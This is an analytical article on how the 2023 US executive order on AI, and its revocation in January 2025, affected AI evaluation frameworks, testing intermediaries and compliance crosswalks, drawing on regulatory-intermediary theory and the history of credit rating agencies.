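# What happens to AI evaluation frameworks when the policy they map onto is revoked: the 2023 US executive order

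## The 2023 executive order on AI and what its revocation did

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. It was broader than any earlier US government document on AI, and GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, counted over 100 requirements for federal agencies in it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

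In the fifteen months between those dates, much other work came to depend on the order. Government scientists wrote testing guidance because of it, researchers sorted their tests by its risk categories, and lawyers drew up tables matching its provisions to their clients' internal controls. Much of this work takes the form of an evaluation framework, which is an organised set of tests, risk categories or required practices for judging an AI system or its developer. A framework's anchor is the text or institution that gives it its categories, its authority or the demand for it. After the revocation, some frameworks stopped. Others continued, including a few that were tied to a new text and a few that kept their old form but changed their content. Part of the explanation is that an executive order has limited power.

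### What an executive order is

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the people who run the federal government. It can be trivial, such as giving federal employees a day off after Christmas (Associated Press, 2025). The Constitution does not mention executive orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, though lawyers accept that presidents have this power. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an order has the effect of law only if the president draws on a power that the Constitution confers or that Congress has delegated.

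An executive order binds officials. It mostly affects companies and private citizens indirectly, when an agency changes a rule, a grant condition or a contract. Biden's order did not bind all of government, since its definition of "agency" left out the independent regulatory agencies, which Biden could only encourage to act. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying primarily to government, which is a fair summary, although one provision reached companies.

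A president can revoke a predecessor's order by signing a new one. Richards notes that the president can do this immediately and without consulting the other branches, unless Congress has written the order's terms into a statute. Congress did so with a series of orders on sanctions against Russia, and a president who wants to end those sanctions must now follow the statute's procedure, but it did not do so with the 2023 order. A revocation can also take effect before it is published. The order revoking Biden's took effect on 20 January 2025, eight days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

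In 2023 it was already foreseeable that a later president might revoke an executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces the history of a rule that required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. George H. W. Bush introduced the rule in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

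### What the order required on evaluation

The order is 36 pages long, and many of them concern visas, competition, hiring and radio spectrum. Its main passages on evaluation are in sections 3, 4 and 10 (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

Section 3(d) defined AI red-teaming as structured testing, often in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation, in which testers act as adversaries to find a system's weak points. These include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or unwanted behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. The definition was broad enough to cover both testing whether a hiring model marks down women and testing whether a chatbot will help with nerve gas, so a change of policy on either subject would call the shared label into question.

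Section 3(k) of the order defined the systems of most concern, which it called "dual-use foundation models". These were, roughly, large general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. The section gave three examples of such tasks, which evaluators could use as a list of things to test for: helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities across many targets; and evading human control through deception.

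In section 4.1 Biden set tasks for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical guidance. NIST had 270 days, which put the deadline at 26 July 2024, to:

- write a companion for generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems;
- write a similar companion to its guide on secure software development;
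- start an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially harmful ones in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- establish guidelines that would enable developers to conduct red-team tests, and help to make testing facilities available.

The order also directed the Secretary of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether models could generate nuclear, biological, chemical or energy-security threats. Section 4.1 did not require developers to use any of the guidance or tools it called for.

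Section 4.2 had more force because it invoked a statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. Under the act, the Secretary of Commerce was to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to. An interim compute threshold of 10^26 operations determined which models were covered. The reports had to cover the companies' training activities, the protection of their model weights (the parameters of a trained model) and the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until NIST had written that guidance, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. At least during that period, the section did not require companies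 to run these tests, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report on it.

Section 10.1 covered the federal government's use and purchase of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, had 150 days to issue guidance. Agencies would have to follow minimum practices when their use of AI affected people's rights or safety, such as checking data quality, looking for discriminatory effects, monitoring systems after deployment, and letting people contest adverse decisions before a human. OMB was also to make recommendations on external testing, including red-teaming, and on independent evaluation of vendors' claims. It did most of this in two 2024 memoranda.

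The 2023 order's last section contains a standard disclaimer that the order creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government. Trump's revoking orders repeat this disclaimer. If NIST had never written its red-teaming guidelines, no company or citizen could have sued under the order to make it do so.

### What was there before

The AI RMF and the companies' safety pledges predate the Biden order, though people often speak of them as parts of it. According to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025), NIST issued the AI RMF in January 2023, the White House then secured voluntary commitments from AI companies, and the order followed in October. In a briefing paper for a hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) traced the AI RMF to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, in which Congress gave NIST the job of developing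 it.

In the order, Biden cited the AI RMF as a step already taken, asked NIST for a companion to it, told the Secretary of Homeland Security to incorporate it into guidelines for critical infrastructure, and had OMB derive minimum practices from it. Section 11 also refers to the voluntary commitments that US companies "have made". The order therefore depended on a framework that already existed, and revoking the order ended one use of the AI RMF without affecting the framework's source.

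### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The White House's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* puts the total revoked at 78 orders and memoranda. Biden's AI order is item (ggg) of section 2, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank (Federal Register, 2025). The opening section of Order 14148 criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but the order mentions AI only in the title of item (ggg).

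The revocation was complete at that point. Section 3(b) dealt separately with the actions agencies had taken under the 78 texts. It required the directors of two White House bodies, the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, to review all such actions and take steps to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. The clause would be pointless if the revocation had already cancelled those actions. Under section 4, nothing in the order impairs the authority that the law grants to an agency.

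Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Its first section has the words "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", yet no clause in it revokes anything by name, and section 5 treats the 2023 order as already revoked. The real business of section 5, as the Federal Register (2025) printed it, is a review specific to AI:

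1. The president's advisers on science and technology, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security review every policy, directive, regulation, order or other action that agencies took under the 2023 order.
2. Together with the agency heads, they identify actions that are, or may be, inconsistent with the new policy or obstacles to it.
3. The agency heads suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to, so far as the law allows.
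4. Where that cannot happen at once, officials grant every available exemption in the meantime.

The policy in question is to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. This is a loose test, because a reviewer could reject a guideline on red-teaming for biological weapons as a burden on developers or accept it as a contribution to national security, and the text doesn't indicate which to choose. Lawyers who wrote to clients that month could not predict the outcome. Winston & Strawn's *Assessing the Impact of President Trump’s Rescinding of Biden’s 2023 Executive Order* (2025) called it unclear how much of the agencies' work the government would undo. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, in the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), expressed the same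 doubt about final regulations based even partly on the revoked order.

Only the two OMB memoranda had a deadline for revision. Section 5(b) gave the OMB director 60 days, until 24 March. The AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, an online guide, dates their replacements to 3 April. So for about ten weeks, agencies' standing instructions on AI were memoranda that OMB had written to carry out a revoked order.

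### Who had to end what

Revoking the order did not by itself undo the work agencies had already done under it, and by January 2025 they had done most of what it required. The law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that, by the Biden administration's own account at the end of 2024, agencies had met their goals under the order apart from a few 2025 deadlines.

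NIST's companion on generative AI was already published and would remain in place unless NIST, or the Commerce Secretary above it, withdrew it. *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted in late January that finished projects like this would probably survive, and that guidelines, continuing programmes and regulations were more exposed. Agencies also have powers of their own. Winston & Strawn doubted that the revocation would affect the Patent Office's guidance on AI inventions, partly because Congress had given that office its own authority over patent applications. The federal AI testing institute was in a similar position because the Commerce Department had set it up under long-standing powers rather than the order.

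An agency that wants to repeal a final rule must normally go through a public procedure and give reasons a court will accept. The reporting duty in section 4.2 had only reached the stage of a proposed rule, which binds nobody and which an agency can leave unfinished.

A contract binds the agency and the supplier that signed it. If an agency wrote a red-teaming clause into a purchase contract in 2024, that clause held until the parties amended it or the agency ended the contract under its terms. The revocation could change what the agency asked for in later contracts.

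Only Congress can repeal a statute, so the laws behind the order survived its revocation. One was the Advancing American AI Act, under which the order had told OMB to issue yearly instructions for agencies' public lists of their AI uses. Biden and Trump took their definition of artificial intelligence from the same section of the US Code. Other executive orders also stay in force unless a president revokes them. Biden's order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. Trump told the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025 that this emergency "remains in effect", in the letter that opens the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

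Sixteen companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. No official had the power to cancel these, but a company could withdraw its commitment or quietly stop honoring it. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought it an open question whether the companies would keep their commitments.

This is the formal position, but it makes the work that survived look more secure than it is. According to the same explainer, career officials generally respond to a repealed order by starting nothing new, winding down whatever the new administration dislikes, and resuming normal work only after someone has reaffirmed the programme. A guideline can formally stay in force while nobody updates it or checks whether anyone follows it. Issuing an order doesn't guarantee its result either. Obama ordered a first step towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in January 2009,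 and the Congressional Research Service found the facility still open in 2024.

### Dates, January 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST publishes the AI RMF |
| July 2023 | The first companies make voluntary commitments to the White House; 16 have done so by July 2024 |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110; the Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute shortly afterwards |
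| March 2024 | OMB issues its memorandum on agencies' use of AI |
| September 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes a rule on developers' reports |
| October 2024 | OMB issues its memorandum on agencies' purchases of AI |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order through Executive Order 14148 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which starts the review |
| 3 April 2025 | OMB replaces both memoranda |
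| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| July 2025 | The administration delivers the AI action plan for which Executive Order 14179 had called |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign new voluntary commitments with Trump, the 2026 accord, which still stands in December 2026 |

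Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, gave evaluators of cyber capabilities a new presidential policy to work from, seventeen months after Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. It directed agencies to develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities and let developers volunteer new models for a government review of up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the revoked one, but with an emphasis on security rather than safety in the wider sense.

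### Categories, authority and demand

People had attached crosswalks, testing tools and voluntary commitments to the order. A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework to the provisions of another text. In 2024, for example, a bank's lawyer might have matched the bank's check for biased lending decisions to section 10.1(b)(iv) of the order, which calls for assessing disparate impacts. As a testing tool, a researcher might have written 200 questions to find out whether a chatbot would help a novice culture a dangerous pathogen, and filed them under the weapons heading of section 3(k). In an actual example of a voluntary commitment, companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would red-team their models.

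What each framework stood to lose depended on whether the order had supplied its categories, its authority, or the demand for its results. Categories are the headings used to sort tests and risks. They easily outlast a revocation, because the order's text stays in the Federal Register and anyone can copy a list from it without permission. Authority is the power that obliges someone to test or report, or that entitles an official to insist on it. Where the order was the only source of that power, it ended on 20 January 2025. Demand means that somebody wants the result, such as a procurement officer, a regulator, a customer, or a company's own board. Demand can exist without authority. For example, the AI RMF has always been voluntary, yet Winston & Strawn found many companies already following it when the order was revoked.

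The bank's lawyer had taken only a category from the order, since section 10.1 bound agencies and not banks. The row lost its citation, but the bank went on checking its loans for as long as lending law or its own policy required. The researcher's questions never needed authority, but they would fall out of use if no laboratory or agency wanted the scores, even with a heading from section 3(k). The companies' promise was voluntary, so the revocation took no authority from it, but the administration that had asked for it was gone. Developers' safety reports under section 4.2 were the most exposed, because the order supplied the list of subjects, invoked the statute and named the official who would receive the results.

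## What regulatory-intermediary theory predicts when the rule-maker withdraws

The bank's lawyer who matched loan checks to section 10.1 and the researcher who filed test questions under section 3(k) did not help write the 2023 order, and it assigned them no tasks. They worked between the government that issued the order and the companies whose conduct it aimed to change. Political scientists call people and organisations in that position regulatory intermediaries. Most research on them concerns finance, food and factories, but some of it examines what happens to an intermediary's influence when the rule-maker reconsiders, a question that also arises for AI evaluation.

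### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party to the earlier account of regulation as a relation between a rule-maker and a rule-taker. In its RIT model (R → I → T), a regulator (R) adopts a rule to change the behaviour of a target (T), and an intermediary (I) is anyone who works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to bring about that change. Companies, charities, public agencies and even states can be intermediaries. The rule need not be legally binding, so the model covers voluntary guidance such as the AI RMF.

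Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack or would find expensive to acquire. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent. It needs what Abbott and Levi-Faur call operational capacity, which here means people who can run the test and get access to the model. It also needs the expertise of chemists who can tell a working recipe from one that only looks plausible. Few people will believe a passing result unless the testers have some independence from the developer. And the developer may see a respected laboratory as more legitimate than a political appointee. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal's *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* describes intermediaries as drawing on their own capabilities, authority and legitimacy. They often had these assets before any regulator approached them, and a regulator cannot take back assets it did not provide.

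Intermediaries interpret vague rules, advise targets, check compliance and sometimes punish breaches. They also tell the regulator what works in practice, which gives them some say in the next version of the rule.

Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic (2019), in *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries*, distinguish two meanings of "formal". An intermediary can be formal because an authority has endorsed it, or because someone has written down how it should do its job. It can meet either condition, both or neither, which gives four types.

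| | Written procedure | Little written procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by an authority | Formal: auditors who inspect Chinese factories for the Fair Labor Association | Interpretive: large audit firms that advise governments on forced labour |
| Not endorsed | Alternative: industry associations that publish their own guidance on a regulation | Emergent: workers and their families who gradually took part in running private labour schemes |

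NIST was a formal intermediary for the 2023 order, which gave it named tasks and a deadline. AIR-Bench, a set of test prompts with risk categories drawn from government texts and company policies, came from an informal intermediary, a group with an elaborate method but no appointment.

An intermediary can change type by gaining or losing official endorsement. FracFocus, a website with strong ties to the oil and gas industry, let drilling companies disclose their fracking chemicals before most states required it. It had no competitors and looked like a government site. Of the 24 US states with disclosure rules, 22 came to endorse it. A revocation reverses this by removing the endorsement, but it leaves the written procedure in place.

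How much a regulator can withdraw also depends on how it engaged the intermediary. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes delegation, in which a principal hands authority to an agent, from orchestration, in which a governor enlists an intermediary that has means of its own. A president can cancel a delegation, but an orchestrated intermediary loses only the government's support when the president withdraws.

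Intermediaries also form chains. The US Food and Drug Administration enlists bodies that accredit the private auditors who check food imports. Under the 2023 order, a chain ran from the president through the Commerce Secretary to NIST, and from NIST's guidance to the people who tested models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for a chain in which government accredits and supervises private auditors, who do the testing because it takes specialists and long access to confidential material. Legislators have started to build such chains. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law under which a state agency designates evaluators, and a federal discussion draft under which CAISI, the renamed federal testing institute, would license them.

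### Who does what in AI evaluation

| Actor | Place in the model | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Regulator | Powers from the Constitution and from Congress |
| NIST | Intermediary for the president; close to a regulator for organisations that follow the AI RMF | Congress for its mandate and money; the Commerce Secretary for direction |
| Federal AI testing institute | Intermediary | The Commerce Department for staff; developers, through voluntary agreements, for access to models |
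| Benchmark authors | Intermediaries, mostly without an appointment | Research funding and an audience for the scores |
| Testing firms | Intermediaries | Developers, for access and often for fees |
| Developers | Targets; also intermediaries when they test their own models | Customers and investors |

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), an early application of the regulatory-intermediary model to AI, gave the intermediary role to standards bodies and private auditing firms. Developers fill that role more often. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions and an independent third party in 30, with some provisions offering a choice. The sample excludes the United States, but under section 4.2 of the 2023 order, the government would also have relied on the companies under scrutiny for information about themselves.

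The president could give NIST tasks, but NIST also wrote its own guidance, the AI RMF. A company that built its risk management around the AI RMF was following NIST's text and did not need to consult the executive order.

Such overlaps make capture easier. Abbott and Levi-Faur define capture as one actor's domination of another within a regulatory system, and they describe four forms:

- The target dominates the regulator, which is the classic case.
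- The target dominates the intermediary, for instance by paying it and threatening to hire a more lenient one.
- The intermediary dominates the regulator. Inspection firms, for example, press for rules that they can check from a desk, because desk audits cost less than visits.
- The regulator dominates the intermediary. This can keep a wayward intermediary to its task, but it can also stop an expert body from following its professional norms.

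Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, in *Enriching the RIT framework*, stress that much depends on who selects the intermediary. In AI, the developer usually makes that choice. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who tests, who pays and what becomes public. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff.

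### Why credit rating agencies were hard to remove

The most detailed study of a regulator trying to get rid of an intermediary comes from finance. Credit rating agencies are private firms that grade borrowers and bonds by their risk of default. Regulators wrote these grades into their rules, so a bank's required reserves, for example, could depend on the ratings of its assets. Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, asks why the agencies kept their power after the financial crisis, even though they had helped cause it by badly underestimating the risk of mortgage-backed products.

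American regulators first used credit ratings in the 1930s. They began using them widely in the 1970s, when financial markets became more complex and relying on the rating agencies' expertise was cheaper than developing their own. By 2004 at least eight federal statutes, some fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and regulations referred to ratings. Moody's, S&P and Fitch dominated the business and earned most of their income from the borrowers they rated, which gave them a reason to rate those borrowers generously.

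One school of political science, principal-agent theory, holds that a regulator can always take back what it has delegated. Kruck argues that with private intermediaries giving power is much easier than removing it. Disempowerment becomes harder and more expensive:

1. the more power of its own the intermediary has at the start;
2. the more authority the regulator transfers to it;
3. the longer the regulator relies on it.

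These conditions reinforce one another. In Kruck's hypothetical example, a regulator gives an agency ten units of power, and over 25 years the agency combines them with its own resources to gain a hundred more. If the regulator then withdraws the original ten, the agency will hardly notice.

Kruck describes two mechanisms behind this. The material one is dependence, the extent to which a regulator needs an intermediary's resources and cannot get them elsewhere. Long reliance increases dependence, since an agency that can borrow expertise every year has little reason to train its own staff and after some decades may be unable to do the work at all.

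The ideational mechanism works through habit and legitimacy. When regulators use ratings, they signal to investors that ratings are safe to use. Investors come to treat them as normal, and each goes on using them because the others do, whether or not any of them thinks the ratings are good. One banker whom Kruck cites said, "You basically have to go to Moody's and S&P".

### The attempt to write ratings out of the rules

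In early 2010 the Federal Register still contained about 2,000 references to credit ratings. That year the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the crisis, removed references from statutes and required every federal agency to find those in its own regulations and replace them within a year with another standard of creditworthiness.

The regulators could not find good replacements. Uniform rules that ignored risk had encouraged banks to buy riskier assets in the past. Relying on market prices would have amplified booms and slumps. A public rating agency would have been expensive and open to political pressure, and the Federal Reserve told Congress that supervisors lacked the resources to rate assets across hundreds of institutions. Regulators often turned to the banks' own internal ratings instead. Kruck writes this as R → I = T, because the target now did the intermediary's work. This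 arrangement did little to strengthen the state, small banks were poorly equipped for it, and large banks had an obvious incentive to understate their risk.

Congress also tightened supervision of the rating agencies by requiring them to register, disclose information and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Kruck thinks this may have backfired by confirming the agencies' status as indispensable. By Kruck's count, regulators had implemented fewer than half of the act's requirements on rating agencies by the end of 2016.

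Later evidence weakens the claim that removal was impractical. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted six sets of rules to carry out the order, according to its *Statement on Removing References of Credit Ratings from Regulation M*. It adopted five between 2011 and 2015 and the last in June 2023, after proposals in 2008, 2011 and 2022. For some bonds, the 2023 rule replaced the rating with a threshold for the issuer's probability of default. The SEC did complete the removal, although it took thirteen years instead of one.

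Kruck's other claim, that removal would do little to the rating agencies' power, has held up better. SEC staff (2025) reported that the three large agencies held 94.15% of outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, down from 98.8% in 2007. About three quarters of those ratings are on government securities, where the three hold almost all of them. Smaller agencies held nearly a third of the ratings on asset-backed securities, the class that included the failed mortgage products. Private contracts help explain why the three agencies' overall share has stayed so high. Mutual funds, pension plans and insurers routinely require ratings from S&P or Moody's before buying a bond, according to Open Banker, an opinion newsletter critical of the practice. Congress had ordered federal agencies to change their own rules, but that order did not cover these contracts.

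However, the rating agencies are a single case, and all three of Kruck's conditions were strongly present in it, so it can't show which mattered most. It also can't show how powerful the agencies would have become without help from regulators. Kruck accepts that their private standing might have been enough to make them influential, and calls for comparisons between successful and failed attempts at disempowerment.

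### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

After 2008 the regulator tried to remove the intermediary. In January 2025 the White House revoked the 2023 executive order, but the intermediaries remained, so nobody had to replace the benchmarks or testing firms.

An intermediary can lose its role when the government drops the purpose it served, even if it was irreplaceable for that purpose. Financial regulators still needed a measure of credit risk after Congress told them to stop using ratings, and that need protected the rating agencies. The Trump administration had no comparable need for a score showing how well a model matched Biden's policy.

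Rating agencies invented their grades and regulators copied them into law, whereas under the 2023 order many evaluators copied the government's categories into their tests and tables. A rating of AAA meant the same thing after the SEC deleted it from a rule, but the row in the bank lawyer's table lost its citation.

By Kruck's conditions, most AI evaluators were also weak. The order was in force for fifteen months, whereas regulators had relied heavily on ratings for over three decades. The order transferred little authority to outside evaluators, and few of them had a standing comparable to Moody's with investors. The large developers had power of their own, but they were mainly the targets of regulation. NIST and the federal institute are public bodies, to which Kruck expects the argument to apply less reliably than to private intermediaries.

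The part of the theory that applies here is that an intermediary can have several sources of support, and losing one matters less if the others are strong. Kruck draws a warning from this, the "intermediary selection dilemma", in which regulators want capable intermediaries but capable ones are the hardest to control later. Someone who wants safety tests to outlast a change of president would see that difficulty as an advantage and look for an evaluator that the next administration could not easily remove. But the public may not be able to remove that evaluator either, even if it tests badly.

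### Three predictions

Neither Kruck nor Abbott and Levi-Faur made predictions about AI evaluation after a revocation. The three that follow are derived from their work.

**An intermediary that relied on one regulator loses its use when that regulator withdraws.** If the 2023 order supplied a tool's categories and the agencies carrying out the order were its only audience, nobody has a reason to run it or keep it current after January 2025, though it may stay online for years. Some of its tests may become items without a source, meaning tests or categories whose justifying texts have all been revoked. The intermediary lacks Kruck's hundred extra units of power because it had neither the time nor the private standing to accumulate them.

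**An intermediary persists if it has several regulators or if its targets want its services.** The rating agencies had both kinds of support. Some AI evaluators get the first kind from regulators outside AI policy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes guidance from the Emirates' central bank under which licensed financial institutions arrange a yearly cybersecurity review of their AI suppliers by qualified outsiders. The repeal of an American order on AI would have little effect on a firm that does such reviews. Demand from targets is also durable, but it creates the same conflict of interest that the rating agencies had. A testing firm whose customers are the developers it tests may survive every election but become steadily less critical of them.

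**An intermediary that depends on the state for staff and access persists, but takes on the new regulator's aims.** A new administration that wants any testing at all will find it easier to redirect an existing team than to recruit another, and the team depends on the state too much to refuse, so the regulator captures the intermediary. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access on which it runs. In the twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes it examined, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. The study is about dependence on foreign institutions and companies,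 so applying it to a change of government is an inference. *Private regulatory capture via harmonization* (2019) also notes that researchers have paid little attention to capture by regulators, so this prediction has the least research behind it.

More than one of these predictions applies to NIST. The AI RMF should remain in use because NIST has a mandate from Congress, but any revision should reflect the new president's aims because NIST is under the Commerce Secretary.

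### Can the theory explain anything that happens?

The main objection is that RIT theory can explain any outcome once it is known. If the federal institute had closed, a theorist could say that it depended on the state. If it had carried on unchanged, the theorist could say that its expertise protected it, and if its work had shifted, that the regulator had captured it. The theorist could also explain any benchmark's survival by saying that someone still wanted it, and a determined researcher will find evidence of such demand.

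The objection succeeds against the basic RIT model. *Enriching the RIT framework* recommends the model as a baseline for more complicated analyses, but a baseline that lets actors change roles and capture run in four directions can classify nearly anything. Kruck's three conditions are more open to refutation because an observer can assess them before knowing the result. The predictions about AI need to be testable in the same way. Since the revocation is almost two years old, this requires defining their categories by facts that predate the outcomes.

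An intermediary had several supports only if, on 19 January 2025 (the day before the revocation), a second text in force called for its work or someone other than an agency carrying out the order was using its results. The prediction about redirected aims applies only to bodies whose staff the government pays. Otherwise, any single-regulator tool that survived in altered form could be moved into that group to avoid counting it against the theory.

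Use also needs a stricter test than whether a tool's web page still works. A tool is in use if, a year or more after the revocation, someone other than its maker has run it or relied on its results for a decision.

With those terms fixed, the following results would count against the predictions:

- **One regulator:** a tool or table with no support except the 2023 order remains in use in 2026 with no new anchor. If its owner has tied it to another text, the prediction survives, though if most owners managed this within a few months it would be true and not worth much.
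- **Several regulators or demand from targets:** an intermediary stops work, or loses most of its users, after the revocation while its other supports remain intact. It would be just as damaging if intermediaries with several supports failed about as often as those with one.
- **Dependence on the state:** the federal institute closes, or it continues with the same subjects and priorities under an administration whose declared aims have changed. A new name proves nothing either way.

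The last test is harder to interpret because models improved quickly in these two years, especially at finding software vulnerabilities, so an institute might have moved towards security work under any president. That shift supports the prediction only if evaluators outside the US government did not make it at the same time, or if the institute dropped subjects that those evaluators kept.

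## Compliance crosswalks after the revocation

Crosswalks take little work to make, and because nobody has to run anything after they are published, they can go out of date without anyone noticing. The bank lawyer's table lost only one citation. How much other tables lost depended on how their authors had built them and on what happened to the texts they cited.

### Building a crosswalk

The usual method has four steps:

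1. Choose a base framework, whose items will form the rows. The AI RMF is a common choice. It sorts its recommendations under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law used these to compare texts as different as an international standard and White House executive orders.
2. Split both texts into items small enough to compare, usually one required or recommended practice each.
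3. For each item in the base, find the items in the other text that ask for the same thing.
4. Record whether each match is full or partial, and leave the cell empty where there is none.

The last step takes the most judgement. Govern 2.2 of NIST's AI RMF calls for an organisation's personnel and partners to receive training in AI risk management. The White House budget office's memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, required the people who operate an AI system to receive training specific to that system. An agency that sent its whole staff on a general course about AI risk would have satisfied Govern 2.2 but fallen short of M-24-10 if the clerks using its benefits software had never learned how that software goes wrong. The match is therefore partial, and a table that shows it as a plain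 tick is misleading.

The share of items that match also depends on which framework is used as the base. TheArtOfService's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a commercial product, compares the OECD's AI principles with the AI RMF. With the OECD principles as the base, the vendor reports direct matches for 3 of 8 items, or 38% coverage. With the AI RMF as the base, it reports direct matches for 7 of 52 items, or 13%. A company that wanted to look well prepared could quote the higher figure, even though both describe the same pair of texts.

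The vendor's counts of gaps are less reliable. The page with the OECD base lists "0" gaps in its headline but five in the paragraph below, and the page with the AI RMF base lists 39 in its headline but 45 in the paragraph. The headline figures look like the number of items minus the number of mappings, since 52 minus 13 is 39, and 8 minus 13 is negative, which would explain the "0". If so, they measure nothing useful, because one item can have several mappings.

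### When a cited text changes

When an authority withdraws a text that a crosswalk cites, the practices in the table may be as sensible as before, but one column now cites a text with no force. This matters most if the table maps to only that text, because a row that cites several texts still has the others. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, from a non-profit group that works on software security, links 51 weaknesses of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, so losing one framework would do it little harm.

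Replacement causes a different problem, because partial matches with the old text don't carry over to the new one, though an author may be tempted to copy them. For example, an author might have linked the AI RMF's heading on fairness to the requirement in M-24-10 to test AI for significant disparities between demographic groups. The nearest passage in the replacement memorandum asks agencies to describe possible effects on civil rights, so anyone who copied the link would be treating a written description as a test. The only safe method is to compare the base framework with the new text directly.

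A government can also reword a text while leaving most of its substance alone. In September 2026 Trump signed an order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Someone searching new federal documents for "AI" would now miss many of them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defined the new term in a footnote to its new framework for bank examiners. According to the OCC (2026), "Super Intelligence" refers to the technologies previously covered by a definition of artificial intelligence in the US Code, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A crosswalk author can't turn the second half of that definition into a row, but can use the first half to connect old and new documents through the statute.

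The OCC framework would also suit the bank's lawyer better than the 2023 order did, because it covers banks' own credit decisions. But its controls are illustrative, so the lawyer should not record them as obligations.

Document numbers can change too. In M-24-10, OMB referred agencies to the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in a series labelled "AI". In November, NIST (2026) released a draft edition that focuses on attacks against AI agents. The draft is numbered SP 2400-102, carries the label "Super Intelligence", and is open for comment until 18 December. If NIST adopts it, crosswalks to the 2023 edition will need new citations and probably new rows for agents.

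### NIST's own crosswalks

NIST keeps a public list of crosswalks to the AI RMF, and most of them come from other organisations. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a listed crosswalk must map the AI RMF to a resource that is free to use online, reflect the AI RMF accurately, and not advertise a product. NIST staff check submissions against these rules, but listing a crosswalk does not mean NIST endorses it.

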